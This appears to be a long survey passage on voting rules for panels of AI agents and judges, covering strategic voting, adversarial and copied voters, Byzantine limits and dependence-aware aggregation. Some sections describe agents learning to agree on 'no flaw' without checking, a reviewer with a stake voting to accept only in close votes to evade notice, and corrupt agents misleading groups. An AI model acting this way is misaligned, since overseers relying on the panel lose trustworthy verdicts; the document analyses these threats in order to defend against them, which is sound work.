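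For example, suppose the model ranks the options A, B, C, and under plurality rule two of the others vote for B and two for C. If ties go to C, a sincere vote for A elects C, while a vote for B elects B, so the model would do better to vote for its second choice.

The benchmark uses four versions of the prompt. One tells the model to vote according to the ranking, and another tells it to cast whichever ballot produces the best winner. A third reminds the model that honest voting is important, and the last tells it that it is an expert in voting theory. Comparing them would show how much strategic voting depends on the user's request. In half of the elections, a false ballot cannot help the voter, so the benchmark can also detect models that depart from their ranking for no benefit.

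Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report baselines but no results for language models. Random valid ballots improve the outcome in 22 per cent of the elections where improvement is possible, and differ from the sincere ballot in 93 per cent of those where it is not. A model that can apply the rules should do much better on both measures.

There is already some evidence that AI systems can learn to exploit a voting rule. The same paper describes a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections under eight voting methods, with limited information about the other voters. The Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place in each ranking, was relatively easy for the networks to manipulate. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, was relatively hard.

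All of this concerns preferences, which makes it different from the jury problem. With two candidates and majority rule, a voter who knows which one it prefers can never gain by voting for the other. A juror can gain by voting against the verdict its own evidence favors, because it wants the correct verdict and the other votes are also evidence of which one that is. The benchmark's voters have no private evidence, so even a model that always found the best ballot might not account for the fact that, when its vote is decisive, the split among the other votes is evidence about the truth.

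### Rewards for being right and rewards for agreeing

An agent can vote strategically without reasoning about whether its vote will be decisive. If a developer trains several agents and rewards them for how they vote, the agents may learn to cast whichever votes are rewarded.

If the reward depends on whether the group is right, training could lead one of the three reviewers in the earlier example to vote "no flaw" every time, which raises the group's accuracy from 81.0 to 82.5 per cent. But this only helps if the reviewers take different roles. If they are copies of one model with the same prompt, all three may learn to always vote "no flaw", and the panel would then be right only half the time. Changing the voting rule is safer, and in that example it also works better.

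Rewarding each agent for its own correct answers avoids this problem, but can still hide evidence from the team. Suppose one function in ten has a flaw and each agent's check is right 80 per cent of the time. If a check reports a flaw, the odds that there is one are still only 4 to 9. An agent rewarded for being right will therefore sincerely vote "no flaw" whatever its check reports, and will be right 90 per cent of the time. Three flaw reports together would raise the odds to 64 to 9, a probability of 88 per cent, but the votes don't reveal what the checks found.

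The team can avoid this by asking agents for the result of each check, or by asking for a probability and grading it with the Brier score. An agent that believes a flaw is 31 per cent likely gets its best expected score by answering 31 per cent. The team can then combine the agents' evidence and count the base rate only once.

A reward for agreeing with the others is worse than either of these. Suppose two agents' checks are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other. If both report what they find, they agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of the time. If both always answer "no flaw", they agree every time. Neither can gain by reporting a flaw while the other answers this way, so this is an equilibrium, and it earns them more reward than honest reporting.

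A team may create such a reward by accident. If it has no correct answers to compare with, it might rate each agent by how often the agent matches the panel's majority, or train the agents on the majority's answers. High agreement then looks like success even if the agents have stopped checking the functions. To measure accuracy directly, the team could include some functions that it knows are flawed but that the agents can't tell apart from the rest.

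### An agent with a stake in the verdict

An agent has a stake in the verdict if, for example, it is reviewing code that it wrote, or it earns a reward for each change the group accepts. Unlike an adversarial voter, which tries to make the group wrong, such an agent may prefer the correct verdict.

Suppose five reviewers vote on whether to block a function, and each reviewer's independent check is right 80 per cent of the time. If all vote sincerely, the majority blocks 94.2 per cent of flawed functions. If one always votes to accept, the majority blocks only 81.9 per cent. A team could easily notice this reviewer, because it never reports a flaw.

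A reviewer that votes last and sees the other votes can do the same damage less conspicuously. It follows its own check unless the other four votes are split two to two, in which case it votes to accept. It therefore votes against its own check on only 12 per cent of flawed functions, but its vote decides the outcome in all of those cases, so the majority again blocks 81.9 per cent of flawed functions. Its overall record would look like that of a slightly weaker reviewer.

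The team could look for this by comparing the reviewer's accuracy in close votes with its accuracy in other votes. Hiding the votes until all are in, which prevents cascades, also helps here because the reviewer can't tell when its vote is decisive. It can then guarantee the same effect only by voting to accept every time.

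## Corrupted and copied voters

Unlike an agent that only has a stake in the verdict, an adversarial voter is trying to make the group wrong or is controlled by someone who is. It may be highly competent, since it must know the right answer to avoid it every time. *Accord* (2026), a design for juries that settle disputes on a blockchain, therefore treats honesty and competence as separate properties. An honest juror votes for what it believes, which may be wrong, while a bribed one may know the answer and vote against it. *Consensus learning* (2024) points out that methods for combining models usually assume the models are honest.

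### The break-even share

Suppose a fraction f of a large group always votes for the wrong one of two options, and the rest vote independently with competence p. Only the honest voters supply correct votes, so the share of correct votes settles close to (1 − f)p. The majority is right if this is above one half, which requires

f < 1 − 1/(2p).

The same threshold applies to an opinion leader's influence, because a voter who copies a mistaken leader does as much harm as one who votes wrong on purpose.

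| Competence of honest voters | Break-even share of adversarial voters |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9% |
| 0.60 | 17% |
| 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 37.5% |
| 0.95 | 47% |
| 1.00 | 50% |

Small groups lose accuracy well before the share of adversarial voters reaches break-even. Nine honest voters with a competence of 0.8 reach the right majority 98 per cent of the time. If two of the nine are adversarial, at least five of the other seven must be right, which happens 85 per cent of the time.

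| Adversarial voters among nine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 98.0% | 94.4% | 85.2% | 65.5% | 32.8% |

Most of the harm comes from the adversaries' wrong votes rather than the loss of good ones, since the seven honest voters alone would be right 97 per cent of the time. Three adversaries would make up 33 per cent of the group, which is still below the break-even share. A group of 999 with the same share of adversaries, 333, would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but in a group of nine the six honest voters are too few to average out their own mistakes.

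With more than two options, adversaries can do more damage by all choosing the same wrong answer. Let q be the probability that an honest voter picks that answer. The correct answer wins in a large group if (1 − f)p > f + (1 − f)q, or

f < (p − q)/(1 + p − q).

If honest voters are right 40 per cent of the time and pick the adversaries' answer 10 per cent of the time, the break-even share of adversaries is 23 per cent. If honest voters pick that answer 35 per cent of the time, the break-even share falls below 5 per cent. Plurality rule can work with weak voters because their errors are spread across different wrong answers, and coordinated adversaries remove that advantage by concentrating votes on one wrong answer.

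### Hard questions fail first

When competence varies by question, each question has its own break-even share. A large majority gets a question right only if honest competence on it is above 1/[2(1 − f)]. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of question, on which honest voters have competences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95:

| Adversarial share | Competence needed | Questions a large majority gets right |
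|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 80% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 60% |
| 35% | 0.77 | 40% |
| 45% | 0.91 | 20% |

Making a tenth of the members adversarial is enough for the group to get every question of the hardest kind wrong. The average competence of 0.75 would suggest that the group is safe until a third of its members are adversarial.

The same thing happens when difficulty varies smoothly. In Li and Hai's hidden-score model, with a competence of 0.8 and a latent correlation of 0.3, a very large group of honest voters is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If a fifth of the voters are adversarial, the error rate rises to about 15 per cent. A group of the same size whose voters were equally competent but independent would almost never be wrong in either case.

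An attacker who cares about a single function needs its agents to vote wrong only on that function. The agents can vote sincerely on all the others and build up a good record, so a high score on past questions is weak evidence that an agent is honest.

### How an attacker gains votes

An attacker who corrupts agents one at a time must do extra work for every vote, but adding copies can take much less. Douceur described in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how a single participant with many identities can control a large part of a system that relies on redundancy for safety. If a group has m honest voters, each with competence p, about (2p − 1)m copies that always vote wrong are enough to bring the expected vote to a tie. For 100 honest voters, that means 60 copies at a competence of 0.8 and 20 at 0.6.

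Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how easily one person can create many identities. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, reports that the security firm Wiz traced the platform's advertised 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. A poll of the agents would have given the average owner 88 votes. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that copies can distort any process that treats the number of agents as a signal, including reputation scores, where an agent's false identities can vouch for it.

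An attacker can also exploit something the voters share, such as their base model or the document they all read. One flaw then turns many honest agents at once. Suppose each of nine agents has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt:

| Source of corruption | Average corrupt share | Chance that most of the nine are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each agent | 5% | about 3 in 100,000 |
| One flaw that affects all nine | 5% | 1 in 20 |

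The break-even formula uses a fixed value for f. That is reasonable if agents become corrupt independently, because the corrupt share of a large group then stays close to its average. With a shared flaw, the share is usually zero and occasionally 100 per cent. An average of 5 per cent, though far below break-even, then means that the whole group is corrupt 5 per cent of the time, and adding more agents with the same flaw does not reduce that risk.

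*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar objection to the standard guarantees for systems with faulty members. These guarantees assume that the number of faulty members is fixed and known, but a fault in a component from a shared supplier can change that number suddenly. The fault doesn't have to be deliberate, since an error in shared training data can change the votes just as a planted instruction can.

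### Agreement and truth

Computer science has a well-known limit of one third on corrupt members, but it applies to reaching agreement. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals around a city who communicate by messenger and must all adopt the same plan. Some are traitors, who may tell different generals different things. Engineers now call a component that can misbehave in any way "Byzantine".

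If generals can misreport what others told them, the loyal ones can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the group. Three generals therefore can't cope with one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims that the commander told him "retreat". Either the commander or the other lieutenant could be the traitor, and the first lieutenant would receive the same messages in both cases. Four generals can cope with one traitor if each loyal lieutenant passes on the order he received to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions he ends up with. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge them, they can cope with any number of traitors.

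Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they didn't try to define one. They reasoned that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. In a jury theorem, by contrast, one of the two options is wrong however close the vote is.

A group can therefore meet one limit and exceed the other. If honest voters have a competence of 0.6 and 20 per cent of the group is adversarial, the group is within the one-third limit and can reach agreement, but the majority vote of a large group will be wrong. If competence is 0.8 and 35 per cent are adversarial, the group is over the one-third limit. However, if one trusted program collects each vote once, there are no conflicting messages to reconcile, and the majority vote of a large group will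 be right.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents often tolerate more malicious members than the one-third limit allows. On school mathematics, they kept their consensus with as many as six malicious agents out of seven (85.7 per cent). This is consistent with the theorem, under which no procedure is safe against every possible traitor once a third of the group are traitors. An agent that can solve the problem itself also has less need to rely on the others' answers.

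### Can AI agents agree at all?

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents could agree on a number when there was no correct answer. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents sent one another a proposal and a reason, then voted on whether to stop. They succeeded if they stopped within 50 rounds and all the honest agents held the same number, provided that at least one honest agent had started with it.

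The agents often failed even when all of them were honest. Across 600 runs, 41.6 per cent succeeded. The success rate was 67.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. Telling the agents that adversaries might be present, when none were, reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

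The researchers then added one to four adversarial agents to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B and ran each setup 25 times. Even one adversary sharply reduced success. In most failed runs the group never settled, and it rarely stopped on an invalid result. The stopping rule probably contributed, because it required two thirds of all agents to vote to stop. If four adversaries vote to continue, all eight honest agents must vote to stop, so a single honest agent can keep the group from stopping.

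A team would at least notice if a group never reached agreement, whereas a wrong majority looks just like a correct one. But Berdoz and colleagues tested only one adversarial strategy and two small models, and their adversaries could not forge identities or send different messages to different agents. The results don't show how often stronger adversaries could get a group to agree on the result they wanted.

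### Trimming extreme answers

One defence for numerical answers is to drop the few highest and few lowest before combining the rest. Suppose seven honest agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 10 and give 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 11 and 12. Their mean is 10. If two adversaries each answer 100, the mean of all nine answers rises to 30. Dropping the two highest and two lowest leaves 9, 10, 11, 11 and 12, with a mean of 10.6. The adversaries can't raise this mean any further by choosing other numbers.

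Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested trimming in a similar agreement game with fifteen honest copies of a small Llama model. Trimming raised the rate of agreement to almost 100 per cent. When they assumed six adversaries but there were none, two or four, all ten runs at each setting reached agreement with trimming, compared with 60, 30 and 20 per cent without it.

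The adversaries in this experiment had instructions to push towards the ends of the range, where trimming removes values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that adversaries who stay within the honest range could evade trimming. The method also requires an upper limit on the number of adversaries, and it discards honest outliers, one of which may come from the only agent to have noticed something. Trimming doesn't help with yes-or-no votes, because dropping equal numbers from both ends never changes which side has the majority.

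### The limit on counting answers

Could a cleverer way of counting protect a group whose majority is corrupt? *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that it can't, for any rule with these properties:

- It uses only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them.
- It treats all agents alike.
- It treats all possible answers alike.

If such a rule picks the correct answer more than half the time whenever corrupt agents are a minority, it must do so less than half the time when they have the smallest possible majority. The proof assumes that honest agents are always right and that corrupt agents all give the same wrong answer.

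Suppose three of five agents answer A and two answer B. If the two are corrupt, A is correct, so the rule must choose A more than half the time. But the same votes can come from three corrupt agents and two honest ones, in which case B is correct. Because the votes are the same, the rule still chooses A more than half the time and is usually wrong. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) similarly swaps the honest and corrupt voters to show that no ranking algorithm can be reliable once half the voters are adversarial.

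A team can avoid the limit by giving up one of the three properties. It can trust some agents more than others, if it has good grounds to, or it can examine the agents' reasons.

### Letting a minority explain

*The Consensus Trap* also tests a method that uses the agents' reasoning. Five agents take turns extending one answer, adding up to 100 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, so an honest agent can correct a mistake before the group settles on an answer. The group writes five answers this way and then votes on them. In the main experiments, the corrupt agents were copies of the same model with a note added to their prompts that a particular wrong answer was definitely correct.

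The table gives the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from a plain vote of five separate answers. It covers five models and six benchmarks of mathematics and logic:

| Method | One or two of five corrupt | Three or four of five corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, then a vote | −5.2 | +4.0 |
| Shared writing, then a vote | +0.1 | +25.1 |

With three corrupt agents, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on a set of algebra problems was 11.1 per cent with a plain vote and 68.5 per cent with shared writing. Shared writing also caused some losses that don't show in the averages. With two corrupt copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same benchmark, it lowered accuracy from 81.2 to 64.1 per cent. In one timing test, shared writing took only about 10 per cent longer than a plain vote.

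These corrupt agents, however, pushed the planted answer only weakly. In a smaller test on 32 questions, an honest turn raised the log odds of the correct answer against the planted one by 0.35 on average, while a corrupt turn lowered them by only 0.05, which is why two honest agents could outweigh three corrupt ones. An agent that has only read a misleading note may drop the idea when it sees a good objection, but one that is trying to mislead the group would presumably argue back. The experiments didn't include agents that adapt in this way, and they used only questions with checkable answers.

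Sharing reasons also lets corrupt agents persuade honest ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites work by Cui and Du in which a corrupt minority used confident arguments to pull the other agents in a debate towards its own answer. This is easier when honest agents conform to what they read. Weighting votes by self-reported confidence is also a poor approach, because an adversary can always claim to be certain. The method in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore has the receiving agent judge how much confidence an answer deserves.

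### Who gets a vote?

A team that starts its own agents knows how many there are, but an open group, such as a marketplace where anyone's agents can rate a product, has to find out who is behind each vote. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, copied voters are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Even with certification, one owner can hold many valid identities, a threat that *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes in its design for agent identities. Methods that prove someone is a unique human don't work for software that anyone can easily duplicate. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests relying on a model's recognisable traits, a statement from its operator or a financial deposit, but says that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct.

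Charging for extra votes is another option. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), studied voters who each want one of two options to win and may vote more than once. If extra votes are free, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to cast them is to follow a unanimous vote and otherwise flip a coin, even when the vote is 100 to 1. Conitzer had proved a similar result for any number of options in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007).

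A better rule is possible if each extra vote costs c, where winning is worth 1. When both options have votes, the leading one wins with probability ½ + c × (its lead), up to a maximum of 1. With c = 0.15, a lead of two votes wins 80 per cent of the time. One more vote raises the chance of winning by at most 0.15, so it is never worth buying. In large groups, leads are usually big enough for the majority's choice to win almost every time. The rule no longer prevents vote-buying if voters can share the cost. With c = 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of voters favouring each option, the best rule that resists such coalitions goes against the majority at least 40 per cent of the time in very large groups.

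A group can also protect the status quo by requiring more than a simple majority for change, an approach by Shahaf and colleagues that *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes. If a share s of the votes is fake, the fake voters and half of the genuine ones together make up (1 + s)/2 of the total, so change should require more than that. With 20 per cent fake votes, the threshold is 60 per cent, and a change needs the support of three quarters of the genuine voters to reach it if the fake voters all oppose it. When one third of the votes are fake, reaching the threshold takes every genuine voter, and with any larger share the fake voters can block every change.

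### Caps on votes per base model

None of these identity checks helps if nine agents with nine honest owners run on one compromised base model. A team can limit the damage by giving each base model one vote, however many agents use it. If one of k base models is compromised, the corrupt share of the vote is then 1/k. This share is below break-even when k exceeds 2p/(2p − 1), which requires at least three base models at a competence of 0.8 and seven at 0.6. As before, the formula holds only when there are many independent honest votes. With three votes at a competence of 0.8, one of them corrupt, the majority is right only if both honest votes are right, which happens 64 per cent of the time.

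The cap may force a team to include weaker models, and the team loses any benefit from extra samples of the best one. The team also has to know which model each agent runs on. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists the possibility that an agent switches to an altered model while running. Base models with different names may still share a flaw from common training data.

A cap doesn't protect against a misleading comment that someone plants in the code, because every model reads it. A test that runs the function and checks what it does is a better safeguard, because its result doesn't depend on anyone believing the comment.

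## Voting rules that allow for correlated errors

Suppose three models check functions for flaws, and half of the functions have one. Models A and B are near-copies that always give the same answer, and they are right 70 per cent of the time. Model C is right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. A and B outvote C whenever they disagree with it, so the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. A rule that counted the pair as one vote would follow C, the more accurate of the two votes, and be right 80 per cent of the time.

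Log-odds weights don't help if the team calculates them as though all three votes were independent. A and B get a weight of 0.85 each and C gets 1.39, so A and B together still outvote C. The team has to know that A and B are near-copies, and if it doesn't have the correct answers to check against, it has to work this out from the votes.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate judges' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It assumes that the votes are independent once the right answer is fixed, and it works as follows:

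1. Give every function a provisional answer, such as the majority's.
2. Treat those answers as correct, and estimate how often each judge reports a flaw when there is one (α) and reports none when there is none (β).
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each function is flawed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, a report of a flaw adds log(α/(1 − β)) to the log odds of a flaw, and a clean report adds log((1 − α)/β), which is normally negative. These weights allow a judge's rate of missed flaws to differ from its rate of false alarms.

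Because the method assumes independence, it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. In the example, A and B always agree with each other, and C agrees with them 62 per cent of the time. Independent judges would produce the same pattern of votes if A and B were always right and C were right 62 per cent of the time. The method therefore rates A and B as perfectly accurate and follows their votes, but its answers are right only 70 per cent of the time.

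In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for combining the votes of 11 to 20 small language models. Dawid and Skene's method was less accurate than a majority vote on three of six tasks, by about 15 percentage points on two of them. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority voting also did better with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, because more complex methods can fit noise in the votes.

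### Estimating dependence between pairs

Adding judges can help expose near-copies. Suppose the team adds model D, which is right 80 per cent of the time and independent of the others. C and D agree 68 per cent of the time, and each agrees with A 62 per cent of the time. If A, C and D are independent and better than chance, these figures imply competences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. A and B must share errors, because they agree more often than the 58 per cent expected of two independent judges with a competence of 0.7.

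But the same votes could arise if A and B were always right and C and D shared errors. So any method that uses only the votes has to make an assumption about what kind of dependence is likely.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrowed a model from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j reports a flaw and 0 if not. For flawed functions, and separately for sound ones, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

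exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The number hⱼ reflects how readily judge j reports a flaw, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to report flaws together. A program estimates these numbers and the right answers in turn, much as in Dawid and Skene's method.

If W is the same for flawed and sound functions, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence. If W differs, the best rule also adds or subtracts points when particular pairs of judges both report a flaw.

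In one of Balasubramanian and colleagues' examples, judges 1 and 3 are similar and judge 2 is different. Judge 1 votes no, and judges 2 and 3 vote yes. A rule that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes independence gives yes a probability of 97 per cent, but the true probability is 4 per cent. Judges 2 and 3 rarely both vote yes, and when they do, the right answer is nearly always no.

### When the best rule's error vanishes

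Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a rule that assumes independence can keep a constant error rate as judges are added, while the best rule's error tends to zero. For example, suppose a very large panel judges functions, half of which are flawed. On sound functions, 30 per cent of the judges report a flaw. On flawed functions, the judges' reports are correlated. Four times out of five, 90 per cent of them report the flaw, and otherwise only 10 per cent do. Every judge is right more often than wrong on both kinds of function.

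When only 10 per cent of judges report a flaw, a rule that assumes independence classifies the function as sound. It is therefore wrong on a fifth of the flawed functions, however many judges vote. The best rule takes into account that 30 per cent of judges report a flaw when the function is sound. It therefore treats a nearly unanimous "no flaw" vote as a sign of a flaw, and is almost never wrong.

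This works only because the judges' shared mistake produces a distinctive vote share. If 30 per cent of judges reported a flaw in the misleading cases too, no rule could distinguish those cases from sound functions. For the same reason, even the best rule in Li and Hai's hidden-score model still makes some errors.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their rules on ten models, including three Claude 4.5 models, three Llama models and two from DeepSeek. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

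| Task | Majority vote | Weights that assume independence | Ising rule, same W | Ising rule, W depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80.4 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Is a summary correct? | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

The gains on the first two tasks come almost entirely from allowing for dependence between the judges. On summaries, most of the gain comes from estimating each judge's own error rates. About half the summaries were correct, so the majority vote on them was barely better than guessing. The rules needed no answer key, but fitting them used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. The comparison doesn't include the best single judge, so it can't show whether a panel was worth using.

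### Separating quality from shared bias

Judges may also err together because they all respond to something other than quality, such as an answer's length. Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, treats each judge's score as the result of true quality and a few hidden influences of this kind. For numerical scores it has four steps:

1. Measure how each pair of judges' scores are related when the other judges' scores are held fixed.
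2. Split these relations into a few direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Take the strongest hidden factor to be quality.
4. Weight the judges' scores by how strongly they reflect that factor.

The third step is the weak point. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method will treat length as quality and reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when there is reason to doubt that the judges respond most strongly to quality. On a set of peer reviews, one of the factors that CARE set aside had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

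A second version of CARE is for votes and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once the hidden factors are fixed, and uses the way scores vary across all three groups to estimate the factors. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with two other rules:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | CARE, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot answer (Chatbot Arena) | 51.7 | 54.6 | 56.4 |
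| Toxic comment (CivilComments) | 69.1 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| Better response (PKU-BETTER) | 70.1 | 55.1 | 77.9 |
| Safer response (PKU-SAFER) | 69.8 | 54.8 | 73.1 |
| Preferred reply (SHP) | 62.6 | 61.2 | 69.5 |
| Preferred summary (Summarize) | 60.0 | 70.5 | 81.4 |

The first version did worse than a majority vote on three of these tasks, so choosing the wrong version can cancel the benefit. It had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical scores. On one of those datasets, CARE had 26.8 per cent less error than a majority vote, which is the paper's headline figure, and about 9 per cent less than a plain average of the scores.

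CARE also helped against a trick that fools many judges at once. Zhao and colleagues submitted phrases such as "Thought process:" in place of answers. The majority vote accepted that phrase as correct 67 per cent of the time, and CARE never did. When the submission was the single word "Solution", the majority vote accepted it 56 per cent of the time and CARE 37 per cent.

### Using answers to predict other answers

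Another approach is the surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017. It picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 60 per cent of a crowd think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they expect 80 per cent of people to agree. The other 40 per cent know that it isn't, but expect 70 per cent to say Sydney. The average prediction is that 76 per cent will say Sydney. Only 60 per cent do, so the rule picks "not Sydney".

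Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the idea to language models. They counted, over many questions, how often a model gives each answer when another model gives a particular answer. These counts replace asking the models for predictions, and they require no answer key. The paper proves that if the models are independent given the right answer and no worse than chance, the right answer's average lead is smaller under the surprisingly popular rule than under a majority vote.

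They therefore reversed it. Their inverse rule compares the number of votes for each answer with the number we would expect if every model had answered differently. In their example, two models are always right and two guess between two options. When both guessers choose the wrong option, the vote is tied, but the inverse rule picks the answer of the first two models because each one's answer can be predicted from the other's.

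The answers of near-copies also predict each other, so in the opening example the inverse rule would choose the answer A and B gave, as majority voting does. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to questions of varying difficulty, but they still assume that every model is better than chance on every question, which rules out questions that mislead all the models.

They also used these patterns to estimate each model's accuracy and set log-odds weights. With four models, including GPT-4o, the accuracies in per cent were:

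| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response (UltraFeedback) | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Who will leave a maternal-health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

Ai and colleagues then looked only at MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17.2 per cent of these questions. Voting with the estimated weights raised this to 24.8 per cent, which still left about three quarters of the answers wrong.

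### Letting agents abstain

A team can also let agents abstain when they are likely to be wrong. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a jury theorem for such groups. Each agent has a fixed competence that is unknown to it. It first answers practice questions and is told after each one whether it was right. It then uses these results to calculate the probability that its competence is above one half, and votes only if that probability exceeds a threshold. For example, an agent that starts by treating all levels of competence as equally likely and gets three of five practice questions right calculates a probability of 66 per cent. It votes if the threshold is 50 per cent and abstains if it is 75 per cent.

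If average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin, and every competent agent has at least some minimum chance of voting, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows. In one of Karge's simulations, half the agents have a competence of 0.75 and half 0.35. With 19 practice questions and a threshold of 50 per cent, about 99 per cent of the better agents vote, but only 9 per cent of the weaker ones do. The voters' average competence is about 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the whole group. If the threshold is too high, good agents also abstain and accuracy falls.

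This kind of calibration needs practice questions with known answers, drawn from the same mix as the real ones. An agent learns from it only how reliable it is on average. A code reviewer with a competence of 0.8 will therefore qualify to vote on every function, including those with misleading comments, where it may be less reliable.

Agents could instead abstain according to how sure they are about the question at hand, but shared overconfidence can make the result worse than that of an ordinary vote. Suppose a misleading comment convinces four of nine reviewers that a function is safe, while the other five suspect a flaw but aren't sure. If everyone votes, the group reports the flaw by five votes to four. If the unsure reviewers abstain, the function passes by four votes to none. Karge's theorem assumes independent agents, and he leaves correlated agents and tests on real language models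 to future work.

### How much can a better rule recover?

On three language tasks, Kohli's panel of nine models was between 7.6 and 22 points less accurate than he predicted for independent judges. The Ising rule beat a majority vote by about 10 points on two tasks, but that doesn't mean it would close much of Kohli's gap. A voting rule can only use the votes that the real judges cast, and those contain less information than the votes of the independent judges in his prediction.

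In the opening example, if the three models had the same competences but were independent, their majority would be right 82.6 per cent of the time. Correlation therefore lowers the majority's accuracy by 12.6 points, and following C recovers 10 of them. But if C's competence were also 0.7, the majority of independent models would be right 78.4 per cent of the time, while the best rule for the correlated votes would be right 70 per cent of the time, the same as the majority, and so would recover none of the loss.

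A better voting rule therefore helps most when less accurate judges have been deciding the majority vote, and helps little when the judges are about equally good and mostly give the same answers. In Kohli's panel, five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes, and the other four added only 0.22. When all nine judges chose the same wrong answer, any set of positive weights would still select it.

If every voter misses the same kind of flaw, the votes on functions with that flaw look just like the votes on sound ones, so a rule that uses only votes must treat both alike. Discussion may not expose the mistake either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some small models confidently agree on false claims when they talk to one another, and proposes testing pairs of models on claims known to be false before using the models in a group.

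Knowing even a few correct answers can show which of two accounts is true when the votes fit both. In the opening example, the votes fit both the true account and the one in which A and B are never wrong. When C disagrees with the pair, C is right 63 per cent of the time, so checking five such functions would reveal at least one of the pair's errors 99 per cent of the time. The team would also have to check functions on which all three models agree, because a flaw that they all miss produces no disagreement.

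## Panels of AI judges and human oversight

People who rely on a panel of AI judges often can't check its verdict. They can tell that a forecast was wrong once the outcome is known, but they may not learn that the panel wrongly approved a function until an attacker finds the flaw. The two possible mistakes also differ in the harm they do, since rejecting a sound function wastes some work, while accepting a flawed one may let the attacker in.

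The judges may also share weaknesses with the system they judge. Suppose flaws come in two equally common kinds, and a model detects 90 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second. The model writes some code, reviews it and fixes the flaws it detects. The second kind then makes up 90 per cent of the remaining flaws. A copy of the model that judges the code afresh finds only 18 per cent of the remaining flaws. A judge with the opposite strengths finds 82 per cent, although each judge would find half of a random selection of flaws.

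### A panel of small judges

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared a panel of three smaller models with GPT-4 as a single judge. In their question-answering tests, each judge saw a reference answer and decided whether a model's answer was correct. The table shows how well the judges agreed with people, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

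| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
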